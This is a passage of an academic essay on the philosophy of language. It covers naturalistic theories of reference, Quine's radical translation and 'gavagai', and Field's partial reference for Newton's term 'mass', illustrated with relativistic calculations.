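# Indeterminacy of reference under naturalism: can use fix what a word stands for?

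## What has to fix reference if no mental facts are assumed

Reference is the relation between a word and what the word stands for. The name "Socrates" refers to one man, while the general term "philosopher" refers to everyone it is true of, that is, all philosophers. Some writers use "reference" only for names, but Michael Devitt (1998), in *Reference*, uses it for both sorts of word. The debate about indeterminacy needs this broader use because many of its best-known examples are general terms. Philosophers care about reference mainly because they take it to be the core of meaning. On this view, a word's referent is what the word contributes to the truth or falsity of the sentences that contain it.

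Devitt's central question is what makes a word refer to what it does. Naturalists about reference require an answer that doesn't use mental or semantic terms. Since W. V. Quine published *Word and Object* in 1960, several philosophers have argued that the facts this requirement allows don't determine a single referent for each word. The mildest version of this view holds that a few words are indeterminate between close alternatives, while the strongest holds that almost any word could stand for almost anything.

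If a pet rabbit is named Bella, the sentence "Bella is a rabbit" is true because "Bella" refers to that animal and "rabbit" is true of it. An interpretation assigns referents to all the words of a language. The one that English speakers would regard as correct assigns Bella to "Bella" and rabbits to "rabbit". A different interpretation assigns the kitchen kettle to "Bella" and kettles to "rabbit", and it also makes "Bella is a rabbit" true. This second interpretation obviously gets English wrong, but something other than the truth of this one sentence has to make it wrong.

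A candidate referent of a word is anything an interpretation can assign to it without conflicting with the facts that fix reference. If some fact about English speakers rules out interpreting "rabbit" as standing for kettles, kettles are not a candidate. The case is less clear for a child who has never heard of hares and would call any hare a rabbit. Rabbits are a candidate referent for the child's word, and it takes some argument to show that rabbits and hares together are not another.

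### How the referents of words make a sentence true

In the early 1930s, the logician Alfred Tarski worked out the standard account of how what words refer to determines whether sentences are true. Hartry Field (1972), in *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, restated it in a form that shows what it explains and what it assumes. His sample language has names, predicates such as "is a rabbit", function symbols such as "the mother of", the logical words "not", "and" and "every", and variables x₁, x₂ and so on, which work as temporary names. The rules for reference and truth therefore hold relative to a sequence *s* of objects, whose *k*-th member is the temporary referent of xₖ.

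- The variable xₖ refers to the *k*-th member of *s*. A name refers to whatever it refers to, whichever sequence one picks.
- "The mother of *t*" refers to an object *a* if and only if *t* refers to some object *b* and the pair (*a*, *b*) fulfils "the mother of", as every mother-and-child pair does.
- "*t* is a rabbit" is true if and only if *t* refers to some object and "rabbit" applies to that object.
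- "Not A" is true if and only if A is not true, and "A and B" is true if and only if A is true and B is true.
- "For every xₖ, A" is true if and only if A is true relative to every sequence that differs from *s* in the *k*-th place at most.

A complete sentence has no free variables, so it has the same truth value on every sequence, and we can call it simply true or false. Suppose Bella's mother is a rabbit named Clover. In "The mother of Bella is not a rabbit", "Bella" refers to Bella, and the pair (Clover, Bella) fulfils "the mother of", so "the mother of Bella" refers to Clover. "Rabbit" applies to Clover, so "The mother of Bella is a rabbit" is true and its negation is false.

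A finite vocabulary settles the truth values of infinitely many sentences in this way. The rules need as input which object each name refers to, which things each predicate applies to, and which pairs fulfil each function symbol. Field calls this input "primitive denotation". His first conclusion is that Tarski reduced truth to primitive denotation. The rule for names, that a name refers to whatever it refers to, does not explain primitive denotation.

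### The naturalist's demand

Naturalists hold that if "rabbit" refers to rabbits, something makes it so, and that this something can be described without the notions of meaning, belief or intention. Field argues for a strong version of this view, which he calls physicalism, on which chemical, biological, psychological and semantic facts can all in principle be explained by physical facts. He treats it as a high-level empirical hypothesis that has proved useful in the sciences. His example is a woman with two sons, one of whom has haemophilia. Genetics implies that only one of the two ova carried the gene. A physicalist infers that the ova also differed physically and looks for the difference, and biologists who did so laid the chemical foundations of genetics. The opposed view about language, which Field names "semanticalism", is that some semantic facts are basic, so that nothing explains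 why the German word "Schnee" refers to snow.

Tarski thought he had met the demand. His definition of truth contains no semantic terms, because it has a list where Field's version has "what the name refers to". In the list for German names, a name N denotes an object *a* if and only if N is "Frankreich" and *a* is France, or N is "Deutschland" and *a* is Germany, and so on for every other name. Every clause is correct, and neither "refers" nor "means" appears after "if and only if".

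Field replies with the example of valence, a whole number that represents how an element's atoms combine with others (+1 for potassium, −2 for sulphur). A chemist of the 1890s could have defined valence by a list with one clause per element. The list would have been accurate, but it would not have explained why potassium has the valence it has. Early in the twentieth century, scientists discovered the structural properties of atoms that determine valence, which showed that the notion is compatible with physics. If every attempt to find such properties had failed, they would eventually have had to give up either valence or physicalism, even with the list. Field adds that if lists count as reductions, even witchcraft is compatible with physics, provided that witches cast only finitely many spells, because one can define "cast a spell" by listing the pairs of witch and victim.

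It is tempting to answer that Tarski's theory is much more than a list, since it contains the rules for building up truth. Field agrees, and he separates the parts. Tarski's full semantic theory is logically equivalent to the rules given above together with three lists, one each for names, predicates and function symbols. The rules are an important discovery. They also leave primitive denotation unexplained, and all that Tarski's version adds to them is the lists. (Scholars dispute whether Tarski himself wanted the kind of reduction that Field has in mind, but the objection to lists does not depend on it.)

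The argument establishes that reference still has to be explained, but not that it can be. Field was hopeful in 1972, largely because of Saul Kripke's recent suggestion that causal chains connect a name to its bearer. He also allowed that an approximate reduction might be enough, since the reduction of valence is only approximate. In a footnote he set aside names and predicates with no determinate referent, which he thought would need more complex devices.

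Deflationists about reference reject the demand. They hold that there is nothing more to the notion than sentences like "'Socrates' refers to Socrates", which any English speaker can produce. Field suspects Quine of a similar view and concedes that such sentences make the word "refers" reasonably clear. But "gene" and "valence" were clear before anyone reduced them, and their clarity did not show that they fitted into the physical world. Without an account of reference, he writes, "our conceptual scheme breaks down from the inside", because physicalists would be relying on a connection between words and things that does not fit their own theory of the world.

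In *Naturalizing Content*, Paul Boghossian thinks that this line of argument assumes that a property is real only if it depends on properties that physics recognises. He sees no obvious reason to accept this. But he agrees that anyone who accepts the dependence needs a theory to make it intelligible, because otherwise a necessary connection between an arrangement of molecules and a belief about two composers is a mystery.

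In *Intentionality and Naturalism*, Stich and Laurence (1994) respond to Jerry Fodor's version of the demand, which asks for conditions for "R represents S" that contain no semantic terms and no intentional ones (terms for what a mental state is about). If Fodor is asking for a definition, they reply, failure would be harmless, since pigs exist even though nobody can define "pig". This seems right about definitions, but it does not answer Field, who asked for something like the atomic theory of valence and explicitly not for an analysis of a word's meaning. Stich and Laurence also make the broader claim that no reading of "naturalize" makes failure both likely and disastrous, though they admit that a survey of readings cannot prove it.

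### What a naturalist may appeal to

The permitted facts include more than behaviour. Field mentions how a speaker learned a word, what happens in the speaker's brain, and causal networks that run between speakers and from things to speakers. Devitt sorts the naturalistic theories by the causal relation they rely on: the history of a word, its reliable correlation with things, or its biological function. The permitted facts for "rabbit" are as follows.

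| Kind of fact | What it would be for "rabbit" |
|---|---|
| Assent and dissent | Which sentences with "rabbit" in them get a "yes" or a "no" from speakers, and in what surroundings |
| Dispositions | What speakers would say "yes" or "no" to in surroundings they never meet |
| Causal links | Which things set off utterances of the word, including the odd hare in bad light |
| Learning history | Which animals were nearby when a speaker picked up the word, and from whom the speaker got it |
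| Evolutionary history | What the brain mechanisms behind the word did for the speaker's ancestors that explains why they exist |
| Physical structure | The state of the speaker's brain, and the internal make-up that rabbits share |

In the narrow sense, use is how speakers apply, accept and reject sentences, together with their dispositions to do so. This covers the top two rows. In a wider sense, use also includes the causes and history of the practice, which adds the next three rows. The physical make-up of brains and rabbits is not part of use in either sense, but a naturalist may still appeal to it.

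The restriction also applies to the descriptions. "Assent" has to stand for something like a nod or a "yes" when somebody utters the sentence as a question. If it stands for sincere agreement with what the sentence means, the description assumes belief and meaning before anyone has explained them. "Learning" likewise has to stand for a change in a speaker's responses after exposure to rabbits and to other speakers, with no mention of grasping a concept.

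Even all of this may not give a word a single referent. An animal in front of a learner is a rabbit, a mammal and perhaps somebody's pet, all at the same time and place. As Quine pointed out in 1960, it is also a collection of undetached rabbit parts.

### Why "I know what I mean" is not yet an answer

A speaker's knowledge of what she means does not make this inventory unnecessary, though most people first react as if it did. A naturalist need not deny that she knows "rabbit" refers to rabbits. But that knowledge is itself a mental state about rabbits, so we still have to explain what makes it about rabbits rather than kettles. The same problem arises for intentions. Devitt considers the proposal that "this table" refers to whichever table the speaker intends to refer to, and answers that we must then ask what makes her intention about that table.

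A speaker cannot fix what "rabbit" refers to just by defining it. If she says it means a burrowing animal with long ears, then "burrowing" and "ears" need referents too. Devitt says that theories that explain reference this way "pass the referential buck". At some point a word or thought has to connect with the world without help from other words.

We also have reason to doubt that speakers have such good access to what fixes their referents. Hilary Putnam observed that people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm". He also imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the stuff that looks like water and is called "water" is a different compound, XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, an Earthling and her cell-for-cell duplicate on Twin Earth would have associated exactly the same descriptions with "water". If their words nonetheless referred to different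 stuff, as Putnam judged, then nothing inside either head was enough to fix the referent, and looking inward would not have revealed it. Devitt accepts that speakers therefore have no privileged access to such facts, but he reports that many philosophers find this so implausible that they reject causal theories because of it.

### No evidence and no fact

Not knowing what a word refers to is different from there being nothing to know. Suppose an old family diary mentions a rabbit called Bella. The family kept two rabbits, and no surviving record shows which one had the name. But the children were holding one of them when they chose the name, and everybody called that rabbit Bella from then on. This is a case of underdetermination, because a fact settles which rabbit the name refers to but the available evidence doesn't.

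Now suppose the family believed that it had one rabbit, when in truth two look-alikes lived under the shed and came out by turns. The children called "Bella" to whichever appeared, and the name caught on over a summer in which both animals had been about equally often. A complete film of those years, with a record of every brain state, would reveal the same links to each animal. If nothing beyond such links could fix the referent, it is indeterminate which rabbit "Bella" referred to. No fact settles the question, however much evidence anyone gathers. (Whether the name then referred to neither rabbit, or in some way to both, is a further problem.)

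Every argument of this kind depends on the "if" in that example. The step from "the permitted facts fit several interpretations" to "there is no fact of the matter" needs the naturalist's premise that no other facts bear on reference. A semanticalist can accept every step of the same proof and conclude that a basic semantic fact determines the referent where the physical facts do not.

Indeterminacy is ordinary when no fact settles which of a few related candidates a word refers to. In Hartry Field's 1973 example, as Devitt summarises it, no fact settles whether the Newtonian physicists' word "mass" referred to proper mass or relativistic mass, which those physicists did not distinguish. Indeterminacy is radical when it affects almost every word and the candidates have nothing in common. Kettles would then be as good a candidate as rabbits for what "rabbit" refers to, so long as the referents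 of "Bella", "ear", "hutch" and the rest of the vocabulary changed to match.

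## Quine's radical translation, 1960

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist meeting a people with no previous outside contact, to find out how much behaviour reveals about meaning. She has no interpreter, dictionary or related language. Quine calls her task radical translation. He starts there because people learn language from what they can observe of one another, so he sees no justification for comparing meanings except through dispositions to respond to observable stimulation. He uses only assent, dissent and the dispositions behind them, though a naturalist could draw on other facts.

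### From "Gavagai" to stimulus meaning

A rabbit runs past and a villager says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a provisional translation of the whole one-word sentence. To get much further, she has to put the villagers' sentences to them as questions, in surroundings she chooses. Suppose three of those sentences in fact mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". Villagers volunteer one sentence at a time, so if she only listens, she hears each on different occasions and can't tell that a person who says "Rabbit" would also accept "Animal".

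To learn from the villagers' answers, the linguist must be able to tell "yes" from "no". In Quine's example they answer her questions with "Evet" or "Yok", and she doesn't know which is which. She can repeat their own remarks back to them and see which word they use more often, since they will probably agree with most of what they have just said. She can also answer their remarks with each word in turn and see which leaves them calmer. If her later translations go badly, she can revise her guess about which word means "yes".

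George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, thinks that Quine already faces a difficulty over assent. Assent has to be publicly observable, so it can't be inner agreement. Quine once suggested that it was some part of the pattern of activated muscle fibres, but people can rarely observe those outside surgery. This is a real problem for Quine's claim to start from behaviour alone. But even if the linguist could see directly which sentences the villagers hold true, she would still have to work out what the words in those sentences apply to.

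Quine next defines what the questioning is meant to discover. A stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eyes over a short stretch of time, together with whatever reaches the other senses. He uses stimulations and not rabbits because a good fake would get the same "yes", and a real rabbit in poor light might not. A stimulation σ belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence S, for a speaker at a date, if and only if there is some stimulation σ′ that meets this condition:

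- if the speaker were given σ′ and asked S, and then given σ and asked S again, she would dissent the first time and assent the second.

A speaker shown an empty clearing and then a running rabbit would dissent from "Gavagai" the first time she was asked and assent the second. The definition of affirmative stimulus meaning requires this change of answer because assent alone doesn't reveal what prompted it. A villager who believes that somebody is away tracking a giraffe will assent to that all day, whatever is in front of her. Swapping "assent" and "dissent" in the definition gives the negative stimulus meaning. The stimulus meaning of a sentence is the ordered pair of these two classes of stimulations. It includes stimulations that never occur, since the definition concerns what the speaker would do.

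The stimulus meanings of "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" won't match exactly. Quine imagines a local fly that is usually found near rabbits. Villagers who see the fly near an indistinct shape will say "yes" to "Gavagai?", while a linguist who has never heard of the fly will hesitate over "Rabbit?". So Quine concedes that sameness of stimulus meaning is an imperfect substitute for sameness of meaning. His argument about reference doesn't depend on this concession, because it would hold even if the stimulus meanings matched perfectly.

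### Why pointing does not help

The sentence "Gavagai" is right or wrong on a given occasion, while the term "gavagai" applies to objects, and two sentences can match even if their terms do not. The term might apply to rabbits, to undetached rabbit parts (such as an ear or a foot still on the animal), or to rabbit stages, which are brief temporal segments of a rabbit. Some of a rabbit's parts and its present stage are in view whenever the rabbit is, so the same stimulations would prompt assent on all three readings. Quine also proposes the single scattered object made up of all rabbits, and the universal rabbithood. A linguist who settles on whole rabbits is assuming that the villagers, like English speakers, have a short word for rabbits and none for their parts or stages.

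Pointing does not settle whether a word refers to rabbits, rabbit parts or rabbit stages, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it and at its present stage. Pointing only at the ear does not help, since the ear belongs to a rabbit and is at that moment part of a rabbit stage.

A question about sameness or number could separate the candidates. If the linguist points twice and asks "Is this the same gavagai as that?", the answer should depend on whether gavagais are rabbits, parts or stages. But to ask this, she must already know which of the villagers' expressions correspond to "same", to "one" and "two", and to the plural. No particular sight prompts these expressions, as a rabbit prompts "Gavagai", so she has to find them by what Quine calls analytical hypotheses. She divides utterances into recurring pieces and proposes English words and constructions as their translations.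 Her only check is whether the resulting translations of whole sentences agree with the villagers' assent and dissent.

### One conversation under two manuals

Suppose the villagers have a construction "sanu", which the linguist would like to translate as "are the same", a question word "kem", which seems to mean "how many", and a word "dul", which seems to mean "two". She can write two translation manuals. The rabbit manual translates "gavagai" as "rabbit" and "sanu" as "are the same". The stage manual translates "gavagai" as "rabbit stage" and "sanu" as "belong to the same animal".

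| What the linguist does | Question and answer | Rabbit manual | Stage manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points at an animal by a log, and again a minute later when it has reached the stream | "Sanu gavagai?" "Evet" | Are these the same rabbit? Yes | Do these rabbit stages belong to the same animal? Yes |
| Points at two animals sitting side by side | "Sanu gavagai?" "Yok" | Are these the same rabbit? No | Do these rabbit stages belong to the same animal? No |
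| Watches both animals for a minute | "Kem gavagai?" "Dul" | How many rabbits are here? Two | How many animals do the rabbit stages here belong to? Two |

Every answer is correct under both manuals. If the linguist had kept "are the same" for "sanu" while translating "gavagai" as "rabbit stage", the first answer would have been false, because a stage by the log is not identical with a stage by the stream a minute later. The last answer would also have been false, since two rabbits have many stages in a minute. The conversation therefore rules out combining "rabbit stage" with "are the same", but the linguist can change either translation. Likewise, under a manual for undetached parts, if she points at an ear and then at a foot of one animal, the villagers' "Evet" means that the two parts belong to the same animal.

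These answers fit both manuals because two rabbit stages belong to the same animal exactly when they are stages of the same rabbit. Any further questions of this sort she asks will therefore also get answers that fit both.

### Whole sentences

Under the rabbit manual and the stage manual, the term "gavagai" applies to different things, but the sentence "Gavagai" is true on the same occasions. This is indeterminacy of reference. Quine's broader thesis, the indeterminacy of translation, is that two manuals can fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still translate the same foreign sentence into English sentences that nobody would regard as paraphrases of each other. One translation might even be true and the other false, so long as no stimulation would encourage anyone to assent to either.

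Quine is thinking here of sentences with little connection to what is going on around the speaker, and his best-known example is "Neutrinos lack mass". Sentences like "Gavagai" can't illustrate his point, because their translations have to agree in stimulus meaning. A linguist who tried to put "Neutrinos lack mass" into the villagers' language would have to coin words or stretch the meanings of old ones, and no observable reaction would show that she had done so correctly. In general, he argues, she can translate only a few sentences directly from the circumstances in which they are spoken, and she has to rely on hypotheses about words to extend her translations to all the rest.

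Quine offers no actual pair of manuals that conflict in this way. He explains that making one would mean translating an entire language a second time without help from the first translation. That excuses the missing example, but the claim about whole sentences still has much weaker support than the claim about "gavagai", where anyone can inspect the rival translations. Indeterminacy of reference doesn't depend on the claim about whole sentences, because the stage manual would be just as much of a rival even if no two acceptable manuals ever differed over the truth of a sentence.

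### White feet, ears and the past tense

The conversation in the table tests only sameness and number. Gareth Evans tried the rival readings on other constructions in *Identity and predication* (1975), and Williams turned Evans's examples into a set of tests in *Gavagai again* (2007). One test concerns adjectives. Nobody would call a brown rabbit with one white foot a white rabbit, so if "rabbit" applies to undetached rabbit parts, we need to explain what "white" could apply to.

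- If it applies to white things, the foot is both white and a rabbit part, so there is a "white rabbit" present after all.
- If it applies only to parts of white rabbits, the brown rabbit causes no trouble, but no house is ever white.
- If it applies to parts of any white thing, white houses are possible again, and so is the mistake about the foot, because the foot's own parts are parts of a white thing.

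Negation makes the first option look worse. If this animal is the only one in view, that option makes "There is a white rabbit here" true because of the foot, and "There is a rabbit here that is not white" true because of the ears. Speakers accept the second sentence but reject the first.

Jerry Fodor's 1994 objection, which Evans inspired, starts from the fact that nothing is both a rabbit and an ear. If "rabbit" applied to undetached parts of rabbits and "ear" to undetached parts of ears, "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" would be true. Both nouns would apply to an ear on a living rabbit, because it is an undetached part of a rabbit and, if we count a thing as a part of itself, also an undetached part of an ear.

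A defender of Quine can reply by changing the translation of the compound, just as the stage manual changed "same". "White F" would then mean "undetached part of an F that is white as a whole", and "both an F and a G" would mean "undetached part of a single thing that is both an F and a G". The rabbit isn't white as a whole, so its foot is not part of a white rabbit, and every part of the animal is part of a rabbit that is not white. White houses remain white. No single thing is both a whole rabbit and a whole ear, so Fodor's sentence is false, as it should be. Quine allows such repairs. He says a manual may translate a word differently in different contexts, and a translator may adjust the copula and other small words along with identity.

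The drawback of this repair is that the rules for parts keep mentioning whole rabbits, so someone using the manual must find the whole animal before she can decide whether "white gavagai" applies to its foot. Williams reports that Evans thought Quine had neglected simplicity, and that a predicate should apply to objects whose boundaries in space and time matter to speakers. Quine had anticipated something similar. He wrote that linguists prefer to match short words with conspicuous wholes, and that this is good practice so long as nobody mistakes it for "a substantive law of speech behavior".

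Both sides can accept that the boundaries of whole rabbits affect the villagers' answers, since this is true under either manual. They disagree about whether this makes whole rabbits the things that "gavagai" applies to. Quine treats simplicity as a convenience for the translator, while Evans treats it as a condition on a correct account of the language. Naturalism doesn't settle which of them is right. A speaker's sensitivity to a boundary is presumably a physical fact, so a naturalist could side with Evans, but would still need to argue that this fact helps to fix reference.

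Evans also argued that taking "rabbit" to refer to rabbit stages fails for tensed sentences. Either one running stage makes every stage of that rabbit count as running, or "a rabbit was running" can be true when the rabbit no longer exists. Williams answers by distinguishing the claim that a rabbit was running at some past time from the claim that some present rabbit ran earlier. Only the second requires a rabbit that still exists. To express it, he uses a relation between stages of the same animal, which he calls temporal counterparts. "A rabbit was running and is now sitting still" is true if and only if some present rabbit stage is sitting still and has an earlier counterpart that was running.

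These answers form part of a larger project in which Williams writes out rules for the truth of sentences in a fragment of English with tense and possibility. He gives three versions, in which "rabbit" applies to whole rabbits, to momentary stages or to point-sized parts. The stage version has to be modified to handle "John read *War and Peace* yesterday". That sentence isn't true just because John was reading at some moment yesterday, or because he reached the last page then. Williams has to let "read *War and Peace*" apply to a stage relative to a whole interval of time, while "rabbit" needs no such addition. He also points out that the versions require different assumptions, since the one for stages adds the temporal counterpart relation and the one for parts adds a further relation between parts of the same rabbit.

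Quine wrote that there "can be no doubt" that rival manuals can fit all speech behaviour perfectly, but the evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. Williams doesn't think one can prove that the three versions agree on every sentence, as one can for arguments that reassign all referents at once, such as those using Quine's later "proxy functions". Williams's fragment does show that simple counterexamples aren't enough to rule out the interpretations that use stages and parts.

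### From behaviour to physical fact

If the rival manuals fit everything speakers are disposed to say, Quine concludes, there is not even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about" in choosing between them. Peter Pagin (1995) describes this as a move from a premise about knowledge to a conclusion about what there is. The move is surprising for Quine because he thinks, as George notes, that a clear hypothesis about some hidden part of nature is true or false even if no observation could settle it. Why should a hypothesis about the reference of "gavagai" be different?

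George answers that Quine doesn't regard reference as a hidden relation between the villagers' words and things. On Quine's view, when we say that their word refers to rabbits, we are only pairing it with our word "rabbit" in a manual that fits their behaviour. If another manual fits equally well, there is no further fact that either could get wrong. (For a speaker's own language, Quine regards "'rabbit' refers to rabbits" as trivially correct.) This view makes sense of the step, but George also says that Quine assumes it more than he defends it. Field, who compared reference to valence, would not accept it. If chemists had been unable to infer the structure of atoms from the way they combine, that would have given them no reason to conclude that atoms lacked structure.

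Scott Soames examines the step in *The Indeterminacy of Translation and the Inscrutability of Reference* (1999) and finds two arguments for Quine's conclusion. One relies on behaviourism, here the view that facts about behaviour and stimulus meaning determine all the facts about language. The conclusion follows quickly from that premise, and M. G. Yoes records the common complaint that this makes it hardly startling. Soames rejects the premise because he thinks reference also depends on how speakers introduced a word and how later speakers got it from earlier ones. He also doesn't think Quine can defend the premise by a general rule that there is no fact where the evidence doesn't settle a question. Quine believes that evidence doesn't settle any significant scientific theory, so the rule would make physics as indeterminate as translation, and he wants translation to be a special case.

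The other route is to argue that even all the physical facts leave translation open. *Word and Object* contains little argument for this. When Quine defines stimulation, he deliberately sets aside a speaker's "idiosyncratic neural routings" and the private history of her habits. He returns to the brain when he considers a bilingual, who might seem to know the one correct translation between her two languages. He grants that some neural condition may correspond both to a sentence and to her translation of it. But he replies that a second bilingual could have the same speech dispositions within each language and still translate differently.

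That reply shows that behaviour within each language doesn't determine how a bilingual translates, but not that physical facts also fail to determine it. The two bilinguals would differ physically, and a critic could say that this difference is a difference in what they mean. Quine answers that it makes no sense to imagine semantic differences between speakers who match in all their dispositions to verbal behaviour. This answer relies on behaviourism again, at the point where he needed to do without it.

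Michael Friedman (1975), in *Physicalism and the indeterminacy of translation*, asked what it would take for physics to settle translation. As Soames explains his proposal, one theory reduces to another in the strong sense if we can pair each of its basic predicates with a formula of the other theory that is true of the same things, and its theorems follow logically from the other theory and these pairings. Weak reduction pairs each predicate with a set of formulas, perhaps an infinite one, which allows for a mental state that different brains realise in different ways. Indeterminacy would mean that a theory of translation reduces to physics in neither sense. Friedman concluded that Quine had given no compelling argument for this, and Soames considers that conclusion correct but understated. The linguist's difficulty concerns assent and dissent, whereas a reduction could use any physical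 fact.

Asking for more than Friedman does doesn't seem to help Quine. One could require, for instance, that somebody who knew all the physical facts be able to work out what "gavagai" refers to by reasoning alone. Knowing the physical facts may not be enough for that. But Soames doubts that anyone could work out in this way that genes are DNA either, and nobody infers that there is no fact about what genes are.

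So Quine needs behaviourism, or the view of reference that George attributes to him, to conclude that there is no fact of the matter. Soames and Friedman are right that a naturalist who accepts neither can resist that conclusion. But the example is still a problem for a naturalist who rejects behaviourism. As Williams observes, an utterance causally connected with a rabbit is typically also causally connected with the rabbit's parts and its present stage, because all of them are in the same place. A naturalist who adds causes and history to the evidence still has to say which physical fact connects "gavagai" with the whole animal.

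## Field's theory of partial reference, 1973 to 1974

Hartry Field took his example of indeterminacy from the history of physics, whereas Quine's villagers are imaginary and nobody can check whether rival manuals for their language would fit. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Field argued that no fact settles which of two quantities Isaac Newton's word "mass" referred to, although Newton used the word to say many true things. Tarski's rules as they stand can't explain how those statements were true, because they need one referent for each name. Field proposed a weaker relation, partial reference, which a word can have to several things at once.

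### Two quantities where Newton had one

Relativity theory distinguishes two quantities that Newton's physics treated as one. The relativistic mass of a body is its total energy divided by c², where c is the speed of light. Its rest mass, which Field calls proper mass, is its energy excluding the energy of its motion, divided by c². If a body has rest mass *m* and speed *v*, its relativistic mass is *m* / √(1 − *v*²/c²).

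Suppose a particle crosses a laboratory at 0.6c. In units where c and the particle's rest mass are both 1, its relativistic mass is 1/√(1 − *v*²/c²) = 1/√0.64 = 1.25. In a frame of reference that travels with the particle, its speed is 0, so its relativistic mass is 1. Its rest mass is 1 in both frames.

Nobody in Newton's time could have noticed the difference between relativistic mass and rest mass, because Newtonian physicists weighed, pushed and collided bodies at speeds where the two are practically equal. The Moon, for example, travels round the Earth at about one kilometre per second, so its relativistic mass, measured from the Earth, exceeds its rest mass by roughly six parts in a trillion.

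But two Newtonian principles distinguish them. The first, the momentum law, is "Momentum is mass times velocity". In relativity, the particle's momentum in the laboratory is 0.75, which is its relativistic mass times its velocity (1.25 × 0.6). Its rest mass times its velocity is only 0.6, so the law is true of relativistic mass and false of rest mass. The second, the invariance claim, is "Mass is the same in every frame". It is true of rest mass but false of relativistic mass, which is 1.25 in one frame and 1 in another. According to Miranda Vilchis (2014), in *Indeterminación de la referencia y relatividad ontológica*, Field admits that Newton never stated the invariance claim but thinks that Newton and his successors relied on it.

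### Why "neither", "both" and "a third quantity" fail

Physicists' later move towards rest mass doesn't show that Newton was already using "mass" in that sense. Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, reports that the use of relativistic mass had declined over the previous fifteen years and that advocates of rest mass call it "mass". Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, discusses a letter in which Einstein calls it improper to speak of the relativistic mass of a moving body. These are decisions about how to use the word once the distinction between rest mass and relativistic mass is known.

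Field rejects the view that Newton's word "mass" referred to nothing, even though nothing obeys all of Newton's principles about mass. He objects that this view is wrong about the truth of a great many Newtonian statements. For example, Newtonians held that changing a body's velocity by a given amount takes more force if its mass is greater. This is still true in relativity, whichever of the two quantities "mass" is taken to mean. If "mass" referred to nothing, the statement would be false or have no truth value, depending on one's view of names without bearers. The same would be true of a Newtonian's report that some object has a mass between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms.

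The historian of science Thomas Kuhn claimed in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that "mass" had changed its referent. Physicists usually treat Newtonian mechanics as a limiting case of relativity, as Rivadulla observes in *The Newtonian limit of relativity theory and the rationality of theory change* (2004). Kuhn denied that this limit yields Newton's own laws. In a passage that Norton quotes in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (2017), he argued that the referents of the Newtonian and Einsteinian concepts are "by no means identical", because Newtonian mass is conserved and Einsteinian mass can turn into energy. If he was right, Newton was referring to a third quantity, Newtonian mass.

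Field replies that no such quantity has ever existed. Any quantity that obeys the momentum law must equal momentum divided by velocity. For the particle in the laboratory frame, this is 0.75/0.6 = 1.25. In a frame where the same particle moves at 0.8c, its momentum is 4/3, and dividing by 0.8 gives about 1.67. So no quantity can obey the momentum law and also be the same in every frame. We can still say that Newton had a concept of such a quantity, as people have a concept of unicorns, but then his word had no referent, and the objection to "neither" applies again.

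It is closer to the truth to say that Newton's word "mass" referred to both rest mass and relativistic mass, but it can't have referred to each in the ordinary way. If it had, "Mass is the same in every frame" would be true because of rest mass, and "Mass differs from frame to frame" would be true because of relativistic mass, yet these sentences contradict each other. Nor was "mass" ambiguous in the way "bank" is. Someone who says "bank" can usually explain whether she means the river or the money, but Newton could not have explained which mass he meant, because he didn't have the distinction.

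### Partial reference and the truth rule

Field holds that Newton's word "mass" partially referred to both rest mass and relativistic mass, and to nothing else. In a sentence that Miranda Vilchis quotes, he adds that "since it partially denoted each of them, it didn't fully (or determinately) denote either." Ordinary reference is then a special case. A word determinately refers to a thing if and only if it partially refers to that thing and to nothing else. Field treats predicates similarly, except that their candidates are sets of things (or sets of pairs, for a predicate such as "heavier than").

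Field uses interpretations, which he calls structures, to connect partial reference with truth. He states his rule for connecting them in *Quine and the Correspondence Theory* (1974), and his verdicts on Newton's sentences in the 1973 paper agree with it.

- An interpretation is acceptable if and only if every word partially refers to what the interpretation assigns to it.
- A sentence is true if and only if it is true on every acceptable interpretation.
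- A sentence is false if and only if it is false on every acceptable interpretation. If its truth value differs between them, it is neither true nor false.

This is a form of supervaluation. On each interpretation, Tarski's rules for "not", "and" and "every" work exactly as before, since every word then has a single referent. Field adds only the final step, in which we compare the results. If the other words are determinate, Newton's language has two acceptable interpretations, and the particle at 0.6c gives these results:

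| Newtonian sentence | "Mass" as rest mass | "Mass" as relativistic mass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, but the momentum is 0.75 | True: 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75 | Neither |
| Mass is the same in every frame | True: 1 in both frames | False: 1.25 in one frame, 1 in the other | Neither |
| Both of these sentences hold | False | False | False |
| At least one of them holds | True | True | True |
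| Kinetic energy is half of mass times velocity squared | False: 0.18, but the kinetic energy is 0.25 | False: 0.225 | False |
| The same change of velocity takes more force if the mass is greater | True | True | True |

The conjunction is false because an interpretation gives "mass" the same referent throughout a sentence, and whichever quantity that is, one half of the conjunction is false. So Newtonian physics as a whole is false, as everyone thought, but no fact settles whether the momentum law or the invariance claim is the false one. The row below is stranger because "At least one of them holds" is true although neither sentence is true by itself. Some philosophers consider this a serious objection to the rule.

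The kinetic energy formula shows that sentences of an old theory can still be false under Field's rule, rather than all its mistakes becoming "neither true nor false". The formula is false because it is wrong about fast particles on either reading.

Field also uses partial reference to describe how the reference of words changes in a scientific revolution. A word undergoes "denotational refinement" when it comes to partially refer to only some of the things it partially referred to before. A physicist who decides to use "mass" only for rest mass has refined the word. Kuhn was therefore right that we can't always equate an old term with a new one, but it doesn't follow that the old term referred to something that has no place in the new theory.

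Paul Feyerabend went further than Kuhn and claimed that successive theories can be largely logically independent of each other. In *Feyerabend and incommensurability*, Ryan (2002) finds no compelling reason in several causal theories of reference to reject this claim, but thinks Feyerabend has to revise it because Feyerabend also held that such theories contradict each other. Field's treatment of "mass" gives a good reason to reject the claim in the case of Newton and relativity. Relativity implies that Newton's two principles can't both be true, and one can show this without deciding which quantity Newton was referring to.

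### "Heavier than" before Newton

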